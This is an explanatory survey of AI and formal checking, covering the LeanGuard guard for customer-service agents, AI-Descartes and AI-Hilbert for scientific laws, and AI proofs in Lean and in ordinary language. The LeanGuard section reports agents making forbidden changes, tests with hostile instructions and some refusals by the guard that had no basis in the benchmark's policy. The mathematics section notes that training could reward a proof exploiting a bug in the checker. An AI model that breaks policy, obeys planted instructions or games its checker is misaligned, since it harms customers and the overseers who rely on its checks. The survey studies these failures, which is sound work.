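| Forbidden calls that changed something | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks solved | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail tasks solved | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Conversations flagged by an AI judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The zeros follow from the design, since "forbidden" here means LeanGuard's own policy rejects the call. The 33 calls are more informative. They occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, and most skipped a required earlier step or did something the state of the order or account ruled out.

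The true number is probably much higher, because the replay that found these calls could not check whether customers had consented. Yu and colleagues, who did count missing confirmations, found that 66.3 percent of an unguarded agent's changes on the same benchmark's airline tasks broke the policy, or 36.8 percent on a more lenient reading of the confirmation rule. They used a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They also judged their guarded agent by a separate reference version of the policy, which is a fairer test than LeanGuard's. With the guard, violations fell to 2.6 percent of changes in the airline tasks, but 6.9 percent of changes in the shop tasks still broke the rules.

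Sankar and colleagues conclude that LeanGuard with feedback doesn't significantly change task success. That holds overall, where success fell by 1.8 points, but in retail it fell by 7.9 points. The retail fall is probably real, since when they ran one model four times on the benchmark's official test tasks, its retail success dropped from 86.9 to 75 percent.

LeanGuard's policy may be partly responsible. Two of its rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and one of these, which lets an agent modify each retail order only once, contributed to 158 refusals. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls across all three businesses, 164 of them because of the two stricter rules alone and another 72 because of a fault in how the software handled the precision of prices. About one refusal in seven therefore had no basis in the benchmark's policy.

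In separate tests with hostile instructions, LeanGuard blocked most attacks. However, the agents had no permission to change records, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

### What the judge still flagged

LeanGuard had approved every call in the 6.5 percent of guarded conversations that the judge flagged. Either the formal policy left something out or the judge was wrong, and both happened. With feedback, the judge objected to 97 calls:

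| Reason for the objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| Consent, although LeanGuard had a record of it | 38 |
| Facts that LeanGuard could see and the judge could not | 22 |
| The order in which the agent handled requests | 14 |
| Transfers to a human agent | 11 |
| Consent for actions that needed none under the formal policy | 7 |
| Calls that only read data | 3 |
| Other | 2 |

The judge was at a disadvantage in the second row. For example, it was given the conversation but not the phone's location, so it objected when agents switched on roaming for customers whose phones were abroad. The 14 objections about the order of requests were also mistakes, because the benchmark's policy doesn't cover order. The first row is harder to assess because some of the consent records were wrong.

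That leaves about 20 calls where the formal policy may have had a gap. Sankar and colleagues formalized only the rules that a program can enforce on tool calls. Whether an agent should hand a customer over to a human depends on what the customer needs and what the agent has already tried, which no database field records. LeanGuard also doesn't check what the agent says, so the agent can still give a customer false information about a refund.

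Another weakness is that the judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the five agents and played the customers. It therefore graded some of its own conversations, so its percentages are only a rough guide.

### Repairing a refused call

Feedback helped agents correct themselves, though not often. When refusals came with feedback, agents eventually got 9.1 percent of the refused actions through by meeting the missing requirement, compared with 5.5 percent when refusals came without it.

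Lean can also search for a correction. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of its 100-unit budget, and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. The search tries a list of up to 32 edits to the proposal and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows, such as spending 40. The search does not use the agent's model, and the median search took two milliseconds.

Sankar and colleagues ran the search on all 1,613 policy refusals from the benchmark. Only 252 came from wrong argument values, the kind of fault that editing a call can fix. In the rest, the agent needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or should not have made the call at all. The search found a provable repair for 88 of the 252. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

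The proof shows that the policy allows the new call, but not that the customer wants it. People have to specify in advance which edits respect the customer's intention, and a customer who needs 70 units may have no use for 40. The experiment doesn't show how often this is a problem, because the search ran after the conversations had ended. In 22 cases the agent had later made the same correction on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The higher success rate is encouraging, but agents that found the correction themselves may simply have been doing better in general.

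### Can people tell what a policy permits?

LeanGuard's guarantee depends on people reading the rules and noticing mistakes. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested how well people do this with cloud access policies, which state who may open which files. These policies also consist of rules that allow and deny requests, but they don't usually depend on past events.

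Vatsa and colleagues built a tool called PolicySummarizer, which first computes an exact pattern for all the files a policy allows access to. In their example, a musician wants to publish one album's songs and lyrics, and the exact pattern is over 4,000 characters long. A language model shortens it to `(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`, which matches the MP3 files in one folder and the text files in another. The tool then counts how many file names the two patterns share. If the overlap is below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the long pattern instead. For important reviews, they recommend requiring a perfect match, because a lower threshold could hide a single confidential file among millions of harmless ones.

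Forty-one software engineers and graduate students took part in the study. In one task, they had to work out what a policy allowed when one broad rule opened every folder and several narrower rules distracted from it. In the other, they compared two versions of a policy and listed the files that had become accessible or inaccessible. The two versions looked different but gave access to the same files, so the right answer was "none" both times.

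| Question | Correct from the raw policy | Correct with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 61% | 100% |
| Name a file outside the intended folder that it allows | 71% | 85% |
| Which files became accessible? | 44% | 95% |
| Which files became inaccessible? | 39% | 93% |

Everyone answered from the raw policy first and then answered the same questions with the tool, so some of the improvement could come from having a second try. Vatsa and colleagues estimate this effect from the second question, where the tool helped least and the number of wrong answers fell by half. If wrong answers to the last question had also fallen by half without the tool, accuracy there would have risen from 39 to about 70 percent, still well short of the 93 percent they reached with the tool. The estimate assumes that second tries help equally on every question, which a control group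 could have tested.

The left-hand column doesn't have this problem, and its result is more worrying for anyone who relies on human review. Most participants saw changes in access where there were none, even though the policies were far shorter than LeanGuard's 583 lines. The right-hand column is less surprising, since the tool computes the difference between two policies and people only have to read it.

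Language models did no better as reviewers. Vatsa and colleagues gave several of them a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The models built for step-by-step reasoning predicted the right outcome for 59 to 68 percent of the requests, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Grok 3 did best. Several newer versions have since replaced it, so current models may do better.

Rules about past events are probably harder to review than file permissions. *STL* (2023) concludes from an experiment with human readers that specifications in temporal logic are not inherently easy to interpret, and that experts overestimate how easy they are. Automated help is also scarcer, as InfoQ reports that AWS's analysis tools work on ordinary permits but not on Dogwood's rules about the past.

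Because LeanGuard's policies are Lean programs, reviewers can also state a short property that a policy must have and use Lean to prove it. Sankar and colleagues did this for the policy in their hostile-instruction tests, proving that it allows a call only if each of the call's effects is authorized and, where the policy requires confirmation, the call has an unused confirmation. A manager can read and judge such a property more easily than hundreds of lines of code, though someone still has to think of every property that matters.

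## Finding scientific laws that fit both data and theory

A proposed law of nature, such as one describing how stars move, has to fit measurements because people can't choose it the way a company chooses its refund policy. It also has to fit accepted theory, because measurements alone often leave too many candidates.

*Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that looks for scientific laws that fit both data and theory. In one test, it looked for a formula for the time two stars take to orbit each other. The period p is in years, the distance d between the stars is in multiples of the Earth's distance from the sun, and the masses m₁ and m₂ are in multiples of the sun's mass. The program found these three formulas, among others. The last column applies each to an invented pair of stars with masses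 3 and 0.5 at a distance of 40, which is within the range of the data.

| Formula for p | Largest error on the data | Period of the invented pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²) − m₁³m₂² + √(0.4787d³/m₂ + d²m₂²) | 0.15% | 242 years |
| (√d³ + m₁³m₂/√d) / √(m₁ + m₂) | 0.31% | 136 years |
| √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 135 years |

The formula that fits worst is almost exactly Kepler's third law, which in these units is p = √(d³/(m₁ + m₂)) and also gives 135 years. The formula that fits best is useless for the invented pair. (Cornelio and colleagues report data on five pairs of stars, but their table lists only four.)

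### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression fits the numbers in a formula whose form the user has chosen. *Symbolic regression* also searches for the form. The user lists some operations, such as addition, division and square root. The program combines them with the measured variables, fits the constants, and keeps the formulas with the smallest errors. Many programs use genetic programming, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best formulas so far. AI-Descartes instead passes each possible shape of formula to an optimization solver. *AI Descartes* (2021), the preprint of the same work, explains that the system considers only small formulas because the number of shapes grows so quickly. With five operations, there are 60 shapes up to three levels deep, 4,485 up to four and more than ten million up to five.

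Scientists often choose among candidate formulas by weighing accuracy against length. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) calculate how plausible each formula is and argue for using an ensemble of formulas rather than just one. But a short or plausible formula can still contradict known physics. According to *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, some systems add theoretical reasoning because formulas can fit the data well but fail to generalize.

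### AI-Descartes: formulas first, theory afterwards

AI-Descartes generates formulas from data and then uses a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to test whether each one follows from a set of axioms. These are the axioms for two bodies in orbit:

1. m₁d₁ = m₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the bodies from their common center of mass.
2. d = d₁ + d₂.
3. The gravitational force is F = Gm₁m₂/d².
4. The centrifugal force is C = m₂d₂w², where w is the angular speed.
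5. F = C.
6. p = 2π/w.

From 1 and 2, d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂). Combining this with 3, 4 and 5 gives w² = G(m₁ + m₂)/d³, and 6 then gives Kepler's law, p = √(4π²d³/(G(m₁ + m₂))). The forces, the angular speed and the separate distances appear only in the theory, since the data contain only p, d and the masses.

None of the formulas that the program found for orbits followed exactly from these axioms. Even the best one has 0.9967 where the theory has 1. AI-Descartes therefore also computes how far a formula f is from the law f* that the axioms determine:

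distance = the largest value of |f(x) − f*(x)| / |f*(x)| for any x in a range S

The range S usually runs from the smallest to the largest measured value of each variable. The prover returns only yes or no, so the program estimates the distance by testing whether it is below some limit, then raising or lowering the limit and testing again. The program checks whether a formula handles a variable correctly by widening that variable's range tenfold and seeing whether the distance grows.

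| Data | Best formula | Largest error on the data | Distance from theory | Variables handled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 planets of the sun | √(0.1319d³) | 0.64% | 0.52% | both masses |
| The same 8 and 12 planets of other stars | √(0.1319d³/m₁) | 8.19% | 0.52% | both masses |
| Pairs of stars | √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.20% | none |

For the planets, the period is in thousands of days. The formula for the sun's planets leaves out the sun's mass, which is the same in all eight cases, so its effect could not be found from the data. The test that widens the ranges shows this omission. The formula for all 20 planets includes the star's mass but still fails the test for that variable, probably because the planet's mass, which the formula leaves out, matters more when the star is much lighter.

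A formula's distance from the theory also helps separate bad formulas from bad data. The formula for all 20 planets misses one measured period by 8 percent but stays within about half a percent of the theory, so most of the mismatch must come from the measurements. A rival formula with an extra term for the planet's mass is within 11 percent of the theory at every data point, but elsewhere in the range its error is more than 550 times the correct value.

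The prover was less useful for the stars. It ran out of time on the two formulas that fit best, so it could not measure how far they were from the theory. The invented pair shows that a single calculation would have ruled out the top one. The other fails when the stars are close together. At a distance of 1, it gives the same two stars a period of 7.8 years instead of 0.53.

### Moving clocks

A moving clock runs slow by a tiny fraction that depends on its speed v. Einstein's formula for this fraction is √(1 − v²/c²) − 1, where c is the speed of light. Cornelio and colleagues used seven measurements, at speeds of up to 36 meters per second, from an experiment with very precise clocks.

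AI-Descartes did not find Einstein's formula, and no curve fitting could have at such speeds, because the simpler formula −v²/(2c²) differs from Einstein's there by only a few parts in 10¹⁵. In units of 10⁻¹⁵, the simpler formula is about −0.00556v², and the program found −0.00563v². The prover showed that the program's formula stays within 2 percent of Einstein's from 37 meters per second up to 10⁸, a third of the speed of light. Another candidate, v/(1 + 0.00689v) − v, had a smaller maximum error on the data, but the prover could guarantee the same accuracy for it only up to 38 meters per second.

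Cornelio and colleagues then replaced the axiom that light always travels at speed c with a Newtonian one, in which light from a moving source gains speed. The prover confirmed that the new axioms were consistent, but they imply that moving clocks don't slow down. Every candidate formula differed greatly from that prediction, even at the measured speeds. The data were therefore evidence against the Newtonian axioms, even though they don't include most of the quantities in those axioms.

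### Gas on a surface

The last test concerned Irving Langmuir's theory of how much gas sticks to a surface. In the theory, a surface has a fixed number of sites. Molecules land on empty sites at a rate proportional to the pressure and the number of empty sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied ones. When the two rates are equal, the amount of gas on the surface at pressure p is

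q = S₀Kp/(1 + Kp)

where S₀ is the number of sites and K measures how strongly the gas sticks. Both constants depend on the material, so the prover can't derive particular numbers for them. Cornelio and colleagues therefore replaced the numbers in each formula with unknowns, and asked whether some positive values would make the formula follow from the axioms.

They had ten measurements of methane on mica and 17 of isobutane on silicalite, and tested seven formulas for each. The prover showed that two of the 14 followed from the theory and three did not, and it ran out of time on the other nine. They also used the software Mathematica to check five simple properties, such as that the amount of gas is never negative and never falls as the pressure rises. Some of the results:

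| Gas | Formula for q | Largest error on the data | Does it follow? | Properties satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p) | 4.9% | no answer in time | 2 of 5 |
| Methane | p/(0.00927p + 0.0759) | 12.6% | yes | 5 of 5 |
| Isobutane | (p + 3)/(0.584p + 4.01) | 10.1% | no | 4 of 5 |
| Isobutane | p/(0.709p + 0.157) | 51.2% | yes | 5 of 5 |
| Isobutane | (1.74p² + 7.61p)/(p² + 9.29p + 0.129) | 10.0% | no answer in time | 5 of 5 |

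Cornelio and colleagues write that the first methane formula is not derivable, although their table records only a timeout. They are right, because the formula gives a negative amount of gas at a pressure of 0.4.

A formula that can be derived from theory can still be a poor choice. For isobutane, the formula that follows from Langmuir's axioms misses one measurement by half. The last formula in the table follows from a different version of the theory, in which the surface has two kinds of sites. The prover ran out of time on that version too, so the researchers proved this formula and a similar one by hand.

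The simple properties did better than the prover in this case. Four of the 14 formulas satisfied all five properties, and these four are the only ones that follow from one version of the theory or the other. The properties can't explain why a formula holds, but they are much easier to check.

### AI-Hilbert: a law together with its derivation

Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert*, object that AI-Descartes uses theory only to judge finished formulas, so theory and data never improve each other. Their program, AI-Hilbert, uses both from the start. It requires every axiom to be a polynomial equation or inequality, and searches for a law of the form q = 0, where q is also a polynomial.

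Write the axioms as h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0 and so on. If there are polynomials β₁, β₂, … such that

q = β₁h₁ + β₂h₂ + …

then q = 0 follows from the axioms, because every term on the right is zero whenever the axioms hold. The multipliers β are a *certificate* of the derivation, which anyone can check by multiplying out. (When some axioms are inequalities, the certificate also contains sums of squares, which can't be negative.) AI-Hilbert chooses q and the multipliers together to minimize

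Σ |q(xᵢ)| + λ × (size of q − β₁h₁ − β₂h₂ − …)

The sum measures how badly the law fits the data points. The second part measures how much of the law the axioms leave unexplained, and the user chooses the weight λ. Further constraints require q to include the quantity of interest and exclude unmeasured quantities.

For Kepler's law, Cory-Wright and colleagues measure the period in units that remove the 2π. AI-Hilbert found these multipliers, where T stands for m₁d₁d₂² + m₂d₁²d₂ + 2m₂d₁d₂²:

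| Axiom | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| d₁m₁ − d₂m₂ = 0 | −d₂²p²w² |
| (d₁ + d₂)²F − Gm₁m₂ = 0 | −p² |
| C − m₂d₂w² = 0 | (d₁ + d₂)²p² |
| C − F = 0 | −(d₁ + d₂)²p² |
| wp − 1 = 0 | T(wp + 1) |

When we multiply each left-hand side by its multiplier and add the results, every term with a force or an angular speed cancels, leaving Gm₁m₂p² − T = 0. The first axiom simplifies this to p² = (d₁ + d₂)³/(G(m₁ + m₂)), which is Kepler's law. (The paper prints the fourth multiplier without its minus sign, and the terms then fail to cancel.)

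With a complete set of axioms, AI-Hilbert needs no data. It used axioms alone to derive the formula for the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. Setting up the problem took four hours on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory, and solving it took under seven seconds.

### A wrong axiom and a missing one

AI-Hilbert also has to handle contradictory axioms, from which every law would follow. To test this, Cory-Wright and colleagues added a false axiom to the five above, p²m₁ = 0.1319(d₁ + d₂)³. This is AI-Descartes' formula for the 20 planets, which ignores the mass of the lighter body. They let the program use at most five of the six axioms and gave it data on four pairs of stars, where both masses matter. It returned Kepler's law without using the false axiom.

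The limit of five helped the program by fixing how many axioms it should treat as correct. It had more help with the moving clocks, where the researchers identified two conflicting axioms about light and required it to drop one. It dropped the Newtonian one and derived Einstein's formula in six seconds. AI-Descartes had failed to find that formula from the same seven measurements. AI-Hilbert succeeded because the axioms supplied the form of the law and it needed the data only to choose between two theories.

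When an axiom is missing, the program needs more data. With the full theory, four pairs of stars were enough to recover Kepler's law. Cory-Wright and colleagues removed the center-of-mass axiom and tested the program on artificial measurements, which had none of the noise found in real ones. It needed 46 data points to recover the law exactly. With no axioms at all it needed 71, so the four remaining axioms saved only 25 measurements.

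### Networks with a penalty for breaking the equation

A more common way to combine physics with learning is *physics-informed* training, which adds a known equation to a neural network's loss. Suppose a network predicts the height h(t) of a falling ball from the time t. Without air resistance, the ball's acceleration h″ is −g. The loss is then

Σ (h(tᵢ) − hᵢ)² + λ Σ (h″(sⱼ) + g)²

The first sum compares the network's output with the measured heights hᵢ. The second penalizes the network for breaking the equation at times sⱼ that the programmer selects. Like the earlier penalties for invalid paths and rankings, this makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, and it doesn't check the equation at other times.

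AI-Hilbert also minimizes a weighted sum, so a law it finds may follow only approximately from the axioms. But the user can see the unexplained part as an explicit polynomial, or require it to be zero. A network provides no formula or derivation, and it needs the right equation in advance. *AI Descartes* adds that earlier methods of this kind only constrain the function being learned, whereas axioms can also describe unmeasured quantities, such as the forces between two stars.

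Unlike AI-Hilbert, the penalty can use differential equations directly, because a program can calculate a network's derivatives. To derive the speed of a fluid in a pipe with AI-Hilbert, Cory-Wright and colleagues first assumed that the speed depends on the square of the distance from the center, and then had other software do the differentiation. AI-Hilbert's users also have to replace sines and cosines with new variables x and y, where x² + y² = 1. Many theories can't be rewritten as polynomials, and even polynomial theories can be too large. In the researchers' experience, the program could not handle more than 15 variables when the certificate's degree was 20 or higher.

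### Language models and libraries of formal physics

Language models can now propose the candidate formulas. *LLM-SR*, one of the systems cited in *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (2026), has a model write equations as short programs. On the theoretical side, *PhysProver* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a physics theorem in Lean and asks for ten related conjectures, also in Lean, with different assumptions or scope. These conjectures come from existing theorems, not measurements, so proving them is a different task from explaining data.

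A system that looks for laws fitting both data and theory would need a large stock of formal physics to check its proposals against. *Lean4Physics* (2025) provides a framework for college-level problems, and Physlib is a shared Lean library that its developers hope will do for physics what Mathlib does for mathematics. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, report that AI agents are quickly making it easier to add material, though they are better at writing proofs than at choosing definitions. Formalization has already exposed mistakes in published physics. For example, the stability condition that a widely cited 2006 paper gave for a model with two Higgs fields missed some edge cases.

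Choosing definitions matters because Lean can't check whether a definition describes the world. Krippendorf and colleagues define a particle by its velocity and a positive mass, define its kinetic energy as ½mv², and prove that this energy is never negative. If someone forgot the ½, Lean would still accept the theorem. A physicist would have to notice the mistake or compare the formula with an experiment. AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert automatically compare formulas with data.

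*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a review from August 2026, still presents these two programs as examples of the hybrid reasoning that future AI scientists will need.

### When the theory is incomplete or wrong

Both programs have mostly rediscovered known laws from axioms selected by people who knew the answer. AI-Hilbert received Newton's law of gravitation as an axiom, but Kepler published his own law in 1619, almost 70 years before Newton published his. Cory-Wright and colleagues' comparison with the four years Kepler spent on his law is therefore unfair. For most open problems, nobody has a complete list of axioms. Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that few scientific theories exist in machine-readable form, and that the tools for extracting axioms from papers were inadequate when they wrote.

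Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, try to find the missing axiom. They start from a law that fits the data but does not follow from the theory. In their small example, the theory contains x² = ay², where nobody can measure y, and the data show that b²x² = az². Multiplying the theory's equation by b² and subtracting the law leaves

a(z² − b²y²) = 0

so a = 0, z = by or z = −by. Adding any one of these to the theory makes the law derivable. For larger problems, the program splits the solutions of the axioms and the law into their simplest parts, takes candidate axioms from each part, and tests whether each candidate is enough to derive the law. It recovered explanations of Kepler's law and a few others after the researchers had removed key axioms. Like AI-Hilbert, it works only with polynomials, and if no single axiom is enough, it reports that.

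The data contain no values of y, so they can't be used to choose among the three candidates. A physicist may be able to rule some out. For instance, a = 0 is not a serious option if a is the mass of a pendulum, but it might be if a is a temperature in Celsius.

A theory that contradicts the data is harder to repair. Srivastava and colleagues mention that the standard models of the Big Bang predict about three times as much lithium as astronomers observe. A program that accepted only formulas derivable from those models would reject a formula that matched the observations. Adding an axiom would not help, because the wrong prediction would still follow, so someone has to change or drop an existing one. AI-Hilbert can drop an axiom, but it could replace the Newtonian account of light with Einstein's only because the researchers had already included Einstein's in its list of candidate axioms.

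## Proving mathematics with and without a proof checker

A mathematical theorem needs only a proof, unlike a physical law, which has to fit measurements. Lean, a proof checker, can completely check a proof written in its language. Since 2024, AI systems have attempted the same competition problems, and some of the same open research problems, both in Lean and in ordinary language. Mathematics is therefore a good field for comparing learned systems that work under a logical check with those that don't.

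### AlphaProof step by step

A proof in Lean is usually a series of commands called *tactics*, each of which simplifies the current goal or splits it into smaller ones. Suppose the goal is to show that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Write S(n) for the sum. A network working with Lean might proceed like this:

1. The network proposes induction on n. Lean accepts this and replaces the goal with two new ones: that S(0) = 0², and that S(k + 1) = (k + 1)² whenever S(k) = k².
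2. The network proposes simplifying the first goal. Both sides are 0, so Lean marks it as proved.
3. For the second goal, the network proposes ordinary algebra. Lean rejects this, because algebra alone doesn't determine S(k).
4. The network proposes writing S(k + 1) as S(k) + 2k + 1 and replacing S(k) with k². Lean accepts this, and the goal becomes k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)².
5. The network proposes algebra again. This time Lean accepts it, and no goals remain.

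Competition problems need many more steps, and a tactic can contain almost any formula, so a program can't try them all. AlphaProof uses a language model to pick promising tactics. It trains the model with AlphaZero, a method used earlier to learn chess and Go through self-play. The result of a chess game shows AlphaZero which moves were worth making, and in AlphaProof, Lean's acceptance of a proof serves the same purpose as a win.

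Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof's training. People have written too few proofs in Lean to train a large network, so a version of the language model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the paper by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues in *Nature*. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement. The network trained on every proof that Lean accepted, which made it better at proposing steps and let it solve harder problems.

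Mistakes in the translation do little harm here, because if the translator turns a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof can learn by disproving it. The training needs no human graders, and persuasive writing can't earn a reward. But since the network is rewarded for whatever the checker accepts, training would also reinforce a proof that exploited a bug like the two people found in Lean's kernel in July 2026.

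### Olympiad scores with and without Lean

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five students solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which combines a language model with a symbolic geometry engine, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving its formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

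The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver medalist's score and one point short of gold. However, the systems did not work under contest conditions. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days. During that time, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and kept training on them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints* reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 Olympiad in ordinary language, within the students' time limits and without a proof checker or other tools. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think matched that model's score of 35 points, also in ordinary language. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions, whereas three former medalists graded OpenAI's in the company's own test. The start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had also solved five problems,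 with proofs in Lean.

| Year | System | Form of the proofs | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | formal | 28 of 42 | two mathematicians, by the contest's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | ordinary language | 35 of 42 | the Olympiad's coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | ordinary language | 35 of 42 | three former medalists |
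| 2025 | Aristotle | Lean | 5 of 6 problems | Lean, by Harmonic's account |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | written solutions | 42 of 42 | the organizers, by the company's account |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | written solutions | 42 of 42 | announced by the company |

The last two results come from an AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and they had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Seven of the 666 students got full marks. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on LinkedIn that four more models had scored 42 when he gave them the problems. His informal test is much weaker evidence than official grading, and his firm has invested in Anthropic, which made one of the four models.

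By 2025 a learned system could find Olympiad proofs without a proof checker. Aristotle solved as many problems in Lean as the other 2025 systems did in ordinary language, and the 2025 systems had the benefit of another year of progress, so their results don't show that Lean had held AlphaProof back.

The training behind OpenAI's result was more surprising. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that AI could solve such problems in real time, partly because training on long proofs would require so much grading. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said. OpenAI says it used a general reinforcement learning method not designed for the Olympiad, but it has published few details. Training signals for proofs can evidently come from sources other than a proof checker, though a checker's results are the easiest for outsiders to examine.

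OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem of 2025. Two members of the team described this to Scientific American as a step toward solving hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently. Lean rejects AlphaProof's failed attempts, but a model that writes in ordinary language without a checker has to detect for itself when its argument doesn't work.

### Research problems without an answer key

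Research proofs are harder to grade than Olympiad proofs, because Olympiad graders know the answers in advance and have only six problems to mark. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, used ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but had not published. OpenAI shared attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

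The problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open allow a closer comparison. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an agent that searched for formal proofs of all 353 Erdős problems then stated in Lean in an open-source collection. The agent resolved nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, describes a project in which AI worked in ordinary language on 700 Erdős conjectures labeled as open and succeeded on 13.

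The two rates, 2.5 and 1.9 percent, are not directly comparable. According to the survey, the second should not be read as a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were solutions already in the literature and the label "open" was not always reliable. Human experts also had to evaluate the proofs written in ordinary language, whereas Lean could check the formal ones.

A proof found in ordinary language can be checked in Lean afterwards. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. It was tested on two papers on Erdős problems whose proofs AI had helped to discover, including one that Google's agent Aletheia had solved by itself. The system formalized all seven main theorems and the lemmas they needed. The paper argues that when an AI has discovered a proof, a machine-checked version is the real guarantee that the proof is correct.

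Individual mathematicians have adopted the same practice. *Unit fractions with semiprime denominators* (2026) used AI assistants to find constructions, simplify arguments and draft the text, and its proof was formalized in Lean "precisely because the development was AI-assisted".

### The 722 manuscripts

Two of OpenAI's earlier announcements in 2026 came with Lean proofs. In August the company released ten results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model generated the arguments, and the company helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took 88 hours to develop the solution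 and formalization and checking took another 17.

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many without a Lean proof. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately.

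About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and about 216 do not. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers and warns that some unformalized results may have problems.

The warning proved justified within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first three withdrawals. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. These 17 manuscripts are just over 2 percent of the release, but this figure is not an error rate, because nobody could have read all the others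 in a day and one of the corrections concerned only an outdated citation.

Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A sign error in the middle of an argument is the sort of mistake that Lean catches.

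Mathematicians have since found the collection uneven. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed it. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before.

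Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Even if he meant one of the seven, that share is well below 42 percent, so the Lean proofs may cover some fields much better than others.

### Finding a proof and trusting it

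The manuscripts seem to confirm that a model can find research-level proofs without a checker, since more than half of the main results had no formal version when OpenAI published them. Outsiders can't test this properly yet because OpenAI has released neither the prompts nor the model, though it told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can replicate them.

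It is hard to know whether to trust the results because there are so many to check. Three graders can read six Olympiad solutions closely, but if a specialist needed one week for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, checking them all would take almost 14 years of work. Research papers often take longer than a week to check. Even the list of abstracts runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming.

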